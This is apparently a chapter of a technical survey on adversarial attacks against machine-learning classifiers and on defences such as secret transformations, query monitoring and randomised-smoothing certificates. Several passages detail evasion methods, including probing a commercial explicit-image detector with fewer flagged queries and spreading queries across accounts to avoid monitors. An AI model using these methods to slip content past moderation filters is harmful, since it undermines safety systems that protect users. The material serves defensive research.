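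## Attackers who know only part of the system

Wang and colleagues could fool DiffPure without access to it, but PCA and several other transformations protected much better against attackers who didn't know about them than against those who did. Few real attackers know everything about the system, so this protection has some value. Its value depends on what the attacker doesn't know and how easily they can learn it or succeed without it.

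### What a defender can hide

A defender can try to hide any of these:

- the training data
- the features
- the transformation T
- a secret key, which is a random number that selects one transformation from a large family
- the classifier's scores, by returning only a label

Some parts of the system are hard to keep secret. An attacker can often collect data similar to the training data, and only a few image transformations are in common use. A random key is much harder to guess. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, classify attackers who can't see inside the target by what models and data they have of their own, whether they can query the target, and whether it returns a single label, the few most likely classes or all its scores.

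An attacker can make up for missing information by training a substitute model and attacking that instead, or by querying the target and using its answers to trace its decision boundary. An attacker can also combine the two methods.

### Substitute models and transfer

An attack transfers if an input altered to fool the substitute also fools the target. Suppose both are linear, with weights w′ for the substitute and w for the target. The attacker moves the input by a length ε in the direction that lowers the substitute's score fastest, so δ = −εw′/‖w′‖. The target's score then changes by

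w·δ = −ε‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and w′. If the input is at distance d from the target's boundary, the attacker needs ε = d/cos θ to reach it. A perfect substitute costs the attacker nothing extra. At an angle of 60 degrees the change must be twice as long, and at 90 degrees the attack never works.

A hidden transformation can make this angle larger. With a projection B, the target's weights on the original features are Bᵀu, and a substitute trained without B will usually learn different weights. HashTran-DNN caught 93% of altered malware partly because of such a mismatch, since the attackers' substitute had no hashes.

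*On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) tested defences against attacks that did not take them into account. An older attack, which removes the spaces between words and adds the word "love", lowered accuracy by 64 points, but by only 33 once the defender added a step that splits the text back into words. Another step, which reverses character substitutions, cut the average effect of a different attack from 37 points to 7.

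*VertAttack* (2024) tested both situations with an attack that writes words vertically, so that people can still read them but classifiers have trouble. When the target split text into words and the attacker's substitute did not, the target's accuracy under attack rose to 49.2%. The defence helped much less when the attacker's substitute also included this step.

The attacker may also need queries to build the substitute. *Security Theater* (2018) describes an attacker who probes a filter, trains a linear substitute on the results and tests new samples on the substitute before sending them to the filter. Random probes can waste queries because many reveal nothing new, so the attacker has to choose probes carefully.

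### Secret feature subsets

A defender can select features at random and keep the selection secret, instead of hiding a whole transformation. Suppose a filter adds up 100 equally useful features, and each feature of a malicious file is 1 above its neutral level. The file scores 100, and the shortest change that brings the score to zero lowers every feature by 1, which gives a Euclidean length of √100 = 10.

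If the filter secretly uses only 50 of the features, an attacker who knows which ones needs a change of length √50, or about 7.1. An attacker who doesn't know can lower all 100 features by 1, which is again a change of length 10. In this example, secrecy only makes up for the robustness the defender lost by dropping half the features. If attackers learn which features the filter uses, the defender is worse off than with all 100.

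Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization*, tried random feature selection on records of normal and malicious network traffic. They arranged 42 traffic features as small images and trained two convolutional networks on them. They then replaced each network's final layers with a support vector machine that used a random selection of the network's internal features. The smaller network has 1,728 internal features and the larger one has 3,200. For each selection size, they trained 50 support vector machines on different random selections.

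They used eight kinds of attack to alter 500 malicious samples. The table gives the share that the support vector machines still classified correctly, as a range over the attacks. The attacker knows which features the defender chose in the "semi-knowledge" setting but not in the "limited knowledge" setting.

| Network and features kept | Accuracy without attack | Limited knowledge | Semi-knowledge |
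|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 30 | 96.0% | 61–76% | 64–74% |
| Smaller, 200 | 96.0% | 58–60% | 60–64% |
| Larger, 30 | 95.9% | 33–44% | 41–80% |
| Larger, 200 | 96.1% | 67–76% | 62–71% |
| Either, all features | 96.0–96.2% | under 1% | under 1% |

Nowroozi and colleagues recommend 30 or 50 features for the smaller network and 200 for the larger one. At these sizes, whether the attacker knows the chosen features seems to make little difference, but the attacks never used that knowledge. In both settings, the researchers prepared the attacks on the original network, not on a support vector machine.

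Another problem with the limited-knowledge figures is that Nowroozi and colleagues produced them by giving each machine features from many random selections, almost all different from the one it was trained on. In a real system the defender extracts the features, so the machine always gets the ones it was trained on, whatever the attacker knows. Only the semi-knowledge column measures the defence, and it measures how poorly attacks on one classifier transfer to another.

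An attacker who knew the method could do better by training support vector machines on random selections of features and attacking those. The attacker only needs a change that works for most selections, even though there are more than 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 30 features out of 1,728. EOT can search for such a change, as it did against BaRT's trillions of sequences.

### Secret keys

Kerckhoffs' principle permits a secret key, because a defender can replace a leaked key more easily than a leaked design. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) explains that key-based defences are meant to make attacks fail by keeping the attacker from learning anything useful about the model while the key stays secret.

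In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the defender uses a secret key to transform each block of an image, and trains the classifier on images transformed with the same key. The paper tests three adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker guesses the key and uses it to convert altered images back to normal ones. In the second, the attacker uses EOT with 30 different keys, and in the third, the attacker trains a substitute model with their own key. The paper reports that the defence withstood all three attacks, but most of the defences that later failed had also passed their designers' own tests.

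Whether a key helps depends on the classifier. If the key determines how to rearrange the pixels, the matrix B has a single 1 in each row and column, so BᵀB is the identity matrix. For a linear support vector machine, the penalty wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w is then wᵀw, the same as without the key. Training therefore produces the same pipeline for every key, and an attacker can prepare attacks on a substitute that has no key.

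A convolutional network is different because it relies on the spatial layout of the pixels, which both rearranging them and applying PCA destroy. Attacks may then transfer less well, but the network may also become less accurate.

Replacing the key in one of these defences takes more work than replacing a cryptographic key, because the defender must retrain the classifier. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) starts from an existing network, which should make this easier. But even a key that nobody can guess does not hide the classifier's outputs, and an attacker may be able to find the decision boundary from those alone.

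### The theory of evasion by queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a cheap evasion. Their attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of feature values, sees only the label, and starts with one flagged and one passing example. The classifier stays fixed. The cost of changing the attacker's preferred input xᴬ into x is

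a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Against a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Turn the flagged example into the passing one, one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the label must have some weight. This takes at most one query per feature.
2. Use binary search on that feature to find a point very close to the boundary.
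3. From there, change each of the other features until the label flips. The distance gives that feature's relative weight.
4. Return to xᴬ and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the input passes.

Lowd and Meek prove that, for any chosen ε, this gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost using a polynomial number of queries (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem).

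Yes-or-no features are harder because even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method exists for every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find an example that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the passing example and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the result still passes.

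Some classifiers do resist these attacks. For example, suppose a filter on yes-or-no features passes only two inputs, and the attacker knows only the one that is less useful to them. Finding the other takes either a lucky guess or a search that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to learn the weights. Their results cover classifiers whose flagged region or passing region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. These include linear classifiers and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere around normal data.

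The linear filter from the start has weights (3, 4) and b = −5, and the malicious file is at (3, 4). If we measure total change as the sum of the absolute changes to the two features, the files at a total change of exactly 4 form a diamond around (3, 4), with corners at (7, 4), (−1, 4), (3, 8) and (3, 0). The filter flags all four corners. Because the flagged region is convex, everything inside the diamond is flagged too, so the attacker knows after four queries that evasion needs a total change of more than 4. At a total change of 6, the corner (3, −2) passes. The attacker can then narrow the range between 4 and 6 to get close to the true minimum of 5.

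With D features there are 2D corners, so L rounds of narrowing take at most 2DL queries. If D is 100 and the attacker knows at the start that the minimum lies between 1 and 16, getting within 5% of it takes six rounds, or at most 1,200 queries. The table gives the bounds Nelson and colleagues prove.

| Convex region | Measure of cost | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Sum of changes | On the order of L + √L·D, and never fewer than the larger of D and L in the worst case |
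| Passing | Sum of changes or Euclidean length | About D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors |
| Flagged | Euclidean length | At least α^((D−2)/2) in the worst case, where α = (1+ε)²/((1+ε)² − 1) |

With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the last bound is more than 10³⁷ queries, because a sphere has no corners and the closest passing point could be almost anywhere on its surface. That many queries are needed to guarantee a change within 10% of the smallest, but the attacker can get within a factor of √D, here ten, by testing the corners. The D⁵ method is efficient only in theory, since D⁵ is ten billion for 100 features.

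A secret projection B does not protect against these methods. If Bx and Bx′ are both in a convex flagged region, so is every point between them, and the inputs between x and x′ map to exactly those points. The flagged region is therefore still convex in the original feature space, so the attacker can run the same search without knowing B or even that it exists. The same applies to a secret selection of features.

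Rounding violates the assumption of convexity, random transformations violate the assumption of fixed answers, and most neural networks have no convex region even without these transformations. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker must also submit actual emails or programs, and may not be able to produce every feature vector the search requires.

### Scores and labels

Attacks on neural networks therefore rely on methods without such guarantees. If the target returns scores, the attacker can see whether each small change to the input helps. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) distinguishes two ways to mislead such an attacker. Preprocessing changes the input before classification, so it can also reduce accuracy on harmless inputs. Postprocessing changes the reported scores but not the predicted label, so it avoids this loss of accuracy but can't stop an attacker who uses only labels.

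*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which showed that an attacker can evade a classifier using only the labels it outputs. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. It needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks, such as HopSkipJump, reduced the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 1,000. HopSkipJump finds a point on the decision boundary, makes small random changes to it, and uses the resulting labels to estimate which way to move.

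### One unknown preprocessor

Researchers had mostly tested these attacks on the classifier alone, but real systems first crop, resize or compress each picture. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much one such step hinders an attacker who is unaware of it. They attacked a standard ImageNet classifier using only its labels, and tuned each attack separately for each preprocessor. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the changes HopSkipJump needed to cause any wrong label.

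| Preprocessor | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| The same resizing, with bilinear averaging | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression (Hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 |

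Resizing with averaging made the attack about seven times less effective. In tests with a related attack, additional queries stopped reducing the size of the change after about 10,000, and the unaware attacker never did as well as the informed one.

The simpler kind of resizing shows why, because it keeps only 224² of the 1,024² pixels, or 4.8%. A random change spreads its squared length evenly over all the pixels, so only 4.8% of the squared length reaches the classifier. The length that reaches it is the square root of that share, which is 224/1,024, or about 22% of the original. An attacker who needs a change of length 3.6 at the classifier must therefore make one of length 3.6 × 1,024/224, or about 16.5, which is what the experiment found.

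A change of length 3.6 to the small image and one of length 16.5 to the large image alter each pixel by the same amount if they are spread evenly. The unaware attack is therefore no more visible per pixel on the large image than on the small one. It is inefficient only compared with the informed attack, which alters only 5% of the pixels.

For cropping and resizing, the informed attacker shrinks the picture and runs the attack at the size the classifier uses. The attacker then finds the smallest change to the full-size picture that gives the same result after resizing. If resizing multiplies the picture by a matrix M, this change is M⁺δ, where δ is the change to the small picture and M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M. When resizing selects individual pixels, M⁺ puts each change back on the pixel it came from.

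This doesn't work for rounding or JPEG, so the attacker applies the preprocessor to each random change before submitting it. The queries then test only differences that survive preprocessing. The attacker also uses a smooth approximation of the preprocessor to carry the estimated gradient back to the original picture. The informed attacker needed smaller changes against rounding or JPEG than against the classifier alone. This fits the earlier examples in which rounding helped an attacker who knew where the cell edges were.

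### Identifying the preprocessor

To become informed, the attacker can guess the preprocessor and check the guess:

1. Find two images that differ by the smallest possible amount in a single pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the boundary that almost any change that reaches the classifier may flip one of the labels.
2. Guess a preprocessor, such as "resize to 224 × 224 with bilinear averaging".
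3. Alter both images in a way that this preprocessor would completely remove, and submit them.
4. If either label changes, reject the guess. If both stay the same in enough trials, accept it.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify the preprocessing used by public models hosted on Hugging Face, sampling ten models for each experiment. Identifying a crop took an average of 52 queries, a JPEG quality setting took 70, and a resizing operation took 632 when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. When they considered only common sizes and methods, identifying the resizing operation took an average of 49 queries. The attacker needs to do this only once and can reuse the result in every later attack.

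The method works only if the real preprocessor is on the attacker's list. It also assumes that applying the preprocessor twice has the same effect as applying it once, which is not true of learned compression. Chains of preprocessors were also harder to overcome. For resizing, cropping and JPEG together, knowing the whole chain cut the average change needed to produce a chosen wrong label from 283 to 154, compared with 19 without any preprocessing.

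A secret key would prevent the guessing, because there are too many possible keys to list. However, the unaware attacker loses efficiency because the preprocessor discards part of each change, which wouldn't happen with a key that only rearranges pixels. HopSkipJump's random changes would reach the classifier at full length, so the attacker would not need to find the key.

### Penalties for flagged queries

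A defender who can't hide the decision boundary can still make it harder to probe. In every attack Debenedetti and colleagues measured, the target flagged at least half of the queries, and 84% for the Boundary Attack. They reduced this share by changing how the attacker searches for the boundary between a passing image and a flagged one.

Suppose the attacker divides the line between the two images into 1,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about ten queries, roughly five of them flagged. If the attacker starts at the passing image and moves one step at a time, the search may take 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. A compromise is to move about 32 steps at a time until a query is flagged, return to the previous point and continue one step at a time. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

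Debenedetti and colleagues used this kind of search against a commercial detector of sexual images. They adapted RayS, an attack that moves every pixel up or down by the same amount and looks for the best pattern of moves. The original attack made 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to get a typical image past the detector with a change of 32/255 per pixel. The adapted version made 311 queries, 79 of them flagged.

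The detector imposed no penalties, so the estimate of how many accounts an attack would use up is based on Meta's published rules at the time, under which seven violations led to a one-day restriction. At seven flagged queries per account, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the adapted one 12. That would deter someone who wants to post a single picture, but perhaps not a spammer who can send the same altered image to thousands of people.

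Identifying a preprocessor also requires queries, some of which the filter will flag. If it flags about half of them, identifying a common resizing operation would use up about four accounts, and identifying an arbitrary one about 45. The attacker has to do this only once, so it adds little to what a large campaign requires.

More recent attacks are designed to account for unequal query costs. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) replaces binary search with a more cautious version that relies less on queries the target flags. It also changes how the attacker estimates the boundary's direction. HopSkipJump samples evenly around a boundary point, so the target flags about half of the samples, and Debenedetti and colleagues had seen no easy way to reduce that share. The newer method draws more of its samples from the side the target doesn't flag. It achieved lower total query costs and smaller changes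 to the input than existing attacks, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

### Monitoring query histories

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. A defender can also store past queries, including those that were not flagged, and look for groups of near-copies, because most query attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same input. Debenedetti and colleagues mention two systems that do this, including Blacklight, and acknowledge that their measure of stealth does not account for such monitoring.

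The two kinds of monitoring work well together. An attacker who moves towards the boundary in small steps avoids flags but can produce a thousand nearly identical images, which a history monitor is designed to detect. Binary search leaves a shorter history but triggers more flags.

An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts, which works if the monitor compares only queries from the same account. Comparing queries across all accounts counters this, but the monitor then has to distinguish an attack from thousands of people uploading slightly different copies of a popular picture. The attacker could also make the queries less similar, but the results would then reveal less about the decision boundary near the input under attack.

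Attackers can probably best avoid query monitoring by developing their attacks mostly on substitute models, out of the defender's sight. McFadden and colleagues trained their Android attacker this way, and it needed only about seven queries per app. A monitor that waits for dozens of similar queries would miss most of these attacks.

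## Guarantees and theoretical limits

Secrecy and query monitoring make it harder to find inputs that evade the classifier, but those inputs still exist. A certificate rules them out within a stated perturbation budget, even against white-box attacks not yet invented, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing.

### Distances before and after the transformation

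Suppose T never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor L:

‖T(x) − T(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Suppose also that T(x) lies at distance r from g's decision boundary. An attacker who changes x by δ moves T(x) by at most L‖δ‖. Evasion requires a movement of at least r, so

‖δ‖ ≥ r/L.

A small L doesn't help if r shrinks in proportion. Suppose a filter flags values above 3, and a malicious file has the value 5, so the attacker must lower it by 2. The transformation T(x) = x/2 moves the file to 2.5 and the boundary to 1.5. The distance r falls to 1, but L is 1/2, so r/L is still 2.

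T has to shrink the directions in which the attacker can move more than it shrinks the difference between the classes. Suppose a filter's score is x_A + x_B, with the decision boundary at 0, and the attacker can change only x_B. A file at (2, 0) scores 2, so the attacker must lower x_B by 2. If T divides x_B by ten and g still adds its two inputs, the attacker must lower x_B by 20. The distance r from T(x) to the boundary is 2/√2, or about 1.41, and L is 1/10 for changes to x_B, so the formula r/L guarantees only 14.1.

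Training can undo this gain by giving the second input ten times the weight, which lowers r/L to about 2. A penalty on large weights discourages this, as in anti-whitening.

The distance between classes also limits the guarantee, whatever T is. If two inputs from different classes are a distance D apart, T moves them to points at most LD apart. When g classifies both correctly, its boundary crosses the line segment between those points, so at least one of them is within LD/2 of the boundary. The formula therefore can't guarantee more than D/2 for both inputs.

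For some transformations the formula gives no guarantee. Rounding has no finite L, because an arbitrarily small change across a cell edge moves the output by a full step. The compression ratio of 0.23 that Liu and Wei measured for DiffPure can't serve as L, because it is an average over random changes and L must cover the worst one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that provable values of L exist for neural networks but tend to be far too large to be useful.

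### Robust features from a graph of the data

A defender can also try to construct features that an attacker can hardly move, instead of analysing an existing T. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, call a feature f (ε, δ, γ)-robust if there is at most a probability γ that a randomly drawn input x has some x′ within distance ε for which f(x′) differs from f(x) by δ or more. For example, if a feature is (0.5, 0.1, 0.05)-robust, then for at least 95% of inputs no change of up to 0.5 moves the feature by 0.1 or more. A constant feature is perfectly robust but useless, so they also require the feature to vary across the data.

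They construct such a feature from n examples as follows:

1. Connect two examples if the distance between them is at most a threshold τ.
2. Consider all ways of giving each example i a number vᵢ so that the numbers average 0 and their squares add up to 1.
3. Choose the one that minimises the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all connected pairs.

These numbers are the feature's values. They form the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the connections. The minimum in step 3 is the Laplacian's second eigenvalue, λ₂. Nearby examples get similar values, which robustness also requires.

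Suppose the data form two equally large clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and τ is 6ε. The feature then assigns 1/√n to every point in one cluster and −1/√n to every point in the other. If an attacker moves every point by up to ε, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε. Points in the same cluster stay within 6ε of each other and points in different clusters stay at least 8ε apart, so neither the graph nor the feature changes.

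For less tidy data, Garg and colleagues prove that the list of n feature values moves by at most

2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)),

apart from a possible reversal of all the signs. Here λ⁺ and λ⁻ are eigenvalues of the graphs with thresholds τ + 2ε and τ − 2ε. The bound is small if a slightly different threshold hardly changes how easily the graph splits in two, and if no other split is nearly as good. The construction never uses the labels, so a robust feature may say nothing about whether a file is malicious.

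New inputs are a practical problem because they aren't in the graph. To compute the feature for a new input x, the defender measures its distance to all n examples, adds x to the graph, recomputes the eigenvector and takes the entry for x. The robustness bound for new inputs also requires a large training set whose graph has a clear gap between λ₂ and λ₃.

In their test on handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues built a single graph from all 11,000 images, including the test images, which isn't possible for a filter that receives files one at a time. A linear classifier on 20 spectral features did better than an adversarially trained network when the changes to the images were large. But computing gradients through the graph took too much computation, so they generated the altered images by attacking the adversarially trained network instead. The comparison therefore favours the spectral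 features, because the attack was designed for the network.

The more lasting result may be a limit on how robust any feature can be. If any feature of a dataset is robust to changes of size ε, the spectral feature is robust to changes of size ε/6, though its δ is larger by a factor computed from the graph. So if the spectral feature moves too much under changes of size ε/6, no feature is sufficiently robust at ε. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this factor is usually too large for the bound to be informative unless the dataset is extremely large.

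### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for any classifier, including large neural networks. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of x, classifies many such noisy copies and takes the majority result. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the majority label and there are two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

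R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases R to 1.16.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that would lose the most votes when the attacker shifts the input by δ. It turns out to be a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for the original label falls from p to

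Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example with p = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 lowers the linear classifier's share of the votes from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes. Because the classifier could be the linear one, p alone can't justify a radius above 0.64.

Smoothing is also a case of the distance guarantee. Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit change in x, so L = 1/σ. The predicted class changes when p falls to 1/2, where Φ⁻¹(p) = 0, so r = Φ⁻¹(p). The guaranteed distance, r/L, is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p).

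For the linear filter with weights (3, 4) and b = −5, the formula gives the exact distance. The file at (3, 4) scores 20. Noise with σ = 2 gives the score a standard deviation of 2 × 5 = 10, so p is Φ(2), or 97.7%. R is therefore 2 × 2 = 4, the distance calculated earlier.

The defender can't compute p exactly for a neural network, so must estimate it from a sample. A valid certificate uses a lower confidence bound on p, which limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, so R is at most about 2.46σ.

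Unlike most random defences, smoothing doesn't rely on attackers being unable to predict the noise. The certificate applies to the majority vote, so EOT can't defeat it. But the classifier must work on very noisy inputs. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a noise level that gave 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a noise level that gave 44% accuracy.

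These radii are small compared with the perturbation budgets in most attack experiments. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1, or about twelve times the radius of 0.5.

### Smoothing after a projection

Projection can extend a certificate in two ways. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project each picture onto its first k principal components and add the noise there. They then map the noisy points back to pictures and take a majority vote. If the vote is certified with radius R in the smaller space, it is safe from every change δ with

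‖Bδ‖ ≤ R,

where B is the projection. Changes in the discarded directions can be as large as the attacker likes. With B = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the change (4, −3) has length 5 but no effect, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

The certified region is therefore a cylinder instead of a ball, and its volume is much larger. On CIFAR-10, the median volume within the range of possible pictures was at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 85.8%, compared with 87.8%. The ratio of the two volumes, 10¹²⁰², corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 dimensions.

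Volume is also a poor measure of security, since an attacker needs only one direction in which the region is thin. In the directions that B keeps, a change slightly longer than R may succeed, and Pfrommer and colleagues found radii similar to those of ordinary smoothing. They also showed that an unprotected network is vulnerable in the directions that B discards. An attack restricted to those directions succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one, but it needed roughly four times the budget per pixel, so an attacker free to choose would use the other directions.

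Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, increase the radius R by adding noise only in the k directions that the projection keeps. Noise with standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√n in n directions and σ√k in k directions, so σ can be √(n/k) times as large for the same length. They kept 200 of 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel, which allows a factor of 2.26. R grows by the same factor if p stays the same.

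In practice p falls, because all the noise now affects directions that carry information. About half the maximum noise, or 1.13 times the original level, gave a good balance. When at least 35% of CIFAR-10 pictures had to be certified at a radius of 1, accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 50% with ordinary smoothing and about 65% with the projected version. Ordinary smoothing was better at very small radii. The benefit of projection is clearer here than that of PCA as an empirical defence for convolutional networks, probably because smoothing makes the classifier work under heavy noise and projection removes much of it.

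Projection also helps when the attacker can change each feature only by a limited amount. If each of n features can change by up to ε, the total change can have Euclidean length ε√n, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees safety only against changes of up to R/√n per feature, or R/32 for 1,024 features. After projection onto k directions, the divisor lies between √k and √n, so with 200 directions it could be as low as 14.1.

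The exact divisor is the largest sum of absolute values that a vector of Euclidean length 1 can have in the span of the kept directions. Sparse components tend to make it smaller, for the same reason that sparse PCA did better than ordinary PCA against changes to every pixel. Computing the divisor exactly is NP-hard, so Awasthi and colleagues designed a fast method to compute an upper bound, which is enough for a valid certificate.

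### A malware detector with removed feature groups

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo et al., 2026) adapts smoothing to Windows programs. It describes each program by 2,381 features, divided into groups of about 50. To classify a program, the detector makes 50 copies of the program's feature vector. In each copy, it sets a random fifth of the groups to zero and adds normally distributed noise to a tenth of the remaining features. It then classifies each copy and takes a majority vote.

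The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), with a lower confidence bound used for p. In one example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, which gives a lower bound of about 0.78 and, with σ = 0.3, a radius of 0.23. With 50 copies, the radius can't exceed about 0.30 even if the vote is unanimous.

The test used malware that a tool had rewritten without changing its behaviour. The researchers then removed groups of features and added noise to the feature vectors. The table gives the false-negative rates.

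| Share of feature groups disturbed | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|
| None (rewriting only) | 0.20% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 5.23% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 8.08% | 0.22% |
| 30% | 12.08% | 0.30% |
| 40% | 15.86% | 0.40% |

Rewriting the programs hardly affected either detector, so the table mainly measures resistance to random disturbance. The smoothed detector does very well, but it was trained on the same kind of disturbance, and nobody chose the changes in this test to evade it.

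The certificate would make up for this if it were valid, but the proof by Cohen and colleagues requires noise on every feature. Here each feature receives noise in only 8% of copies, stays unchanged in 72% and is set to zero in 20%. Suppose the underlying classifier flags a file whenever one feature is above 0, and a malicious file has the value 0.01. About 76% of copies are flagged, so with enough copies to measure this share accurately, the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But lowering the feature by just 0.02 changes the result in the 72% of copies that leave it unchanged, and the file evades detection.

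Removing groups of features can support a valid certificate of another kind. If the attacker changes features in only one group, and that group survives in a share q of the copies, at most a share q of the votes can change. A majority with a share p of the votes is therefore safe if p − q is above one half. With four fifths of the groups kept, q is 0.8 and p would have to exceed 1.3, which is impossible. If the detector kept only a fifth of the groups, a majority of more than 70% would be enough, but the classifier would have to recognise malware from a fifth of its features.

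Even a valid certificate in feature space may not cover a small change to the real object, because such a change can move the features a long way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem with network traffic in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*.

### Limits that every pipeline inherits

The pipeline g(T(x)) maps original inputs to labels, so it is itself a classifier. Any theorem about all classifiers therefore applies to it, whatever T is. For example, researchers have proved that on some tasks, any classifier with high accuracy on unaltered inputs must have low robust accuracy. They have also proved that for a simple task with two normally distributed classes, robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification, however much computing power the defender has.

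Such theorems limit which classifiers can exist or how much data is needed to find one. A good T may still lead training to a better classifier within those limits. A purifier trained on millions of extra pictures can also add information that the classifier's training set lacks, but those pictures then count as training data too.

### Detecting attacked inputs

Some pipelines reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, as feature squeezing and HashTran-DNN do. This seems easier than finding the right label, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely linked. Call a detector robust at ε for an input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2:

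1. Run the detector on the incoming input x̂. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

If the attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂, the search in step 2 always finds an accepted input, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

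Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject more unaltered inputs, so its ordinary accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy for changes of length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Feature squeezing's reported results on ImageNet imply 67% at a length of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best known classifier. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a large advance in robust classification that their designers had not claimed. Most had not been tested against adaptive attacks, so the more likely explanation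 is that the tests were too weak.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 of the construction is generally intractable, so a fast robust detector could exist even if no fast robust classifier does. Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute therefore don't carry over to detectors. Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing power would help much in practice, because adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images and seems to be limited by a lack of data instead. That is reasonable evidence for images, but finding an efficient version of the construction remains an open problem.

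The proof also requires a measure of change that is the same in both directions. It therefore doesn't cover a malware author who can add features but not remove them, and so may be able to change x into x̂ but not x̂ into x.

### When computing power is limited

Many impossibility results assume an attacker who can find any evading input that exists, but cryptography can make such inputs too hard to find. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes earlier work on tasks where an attacker with unlimited computing power could fool every classifier. The earlier work used digital signatures to build classifiers for these tasks that no efficient attacker can fool.

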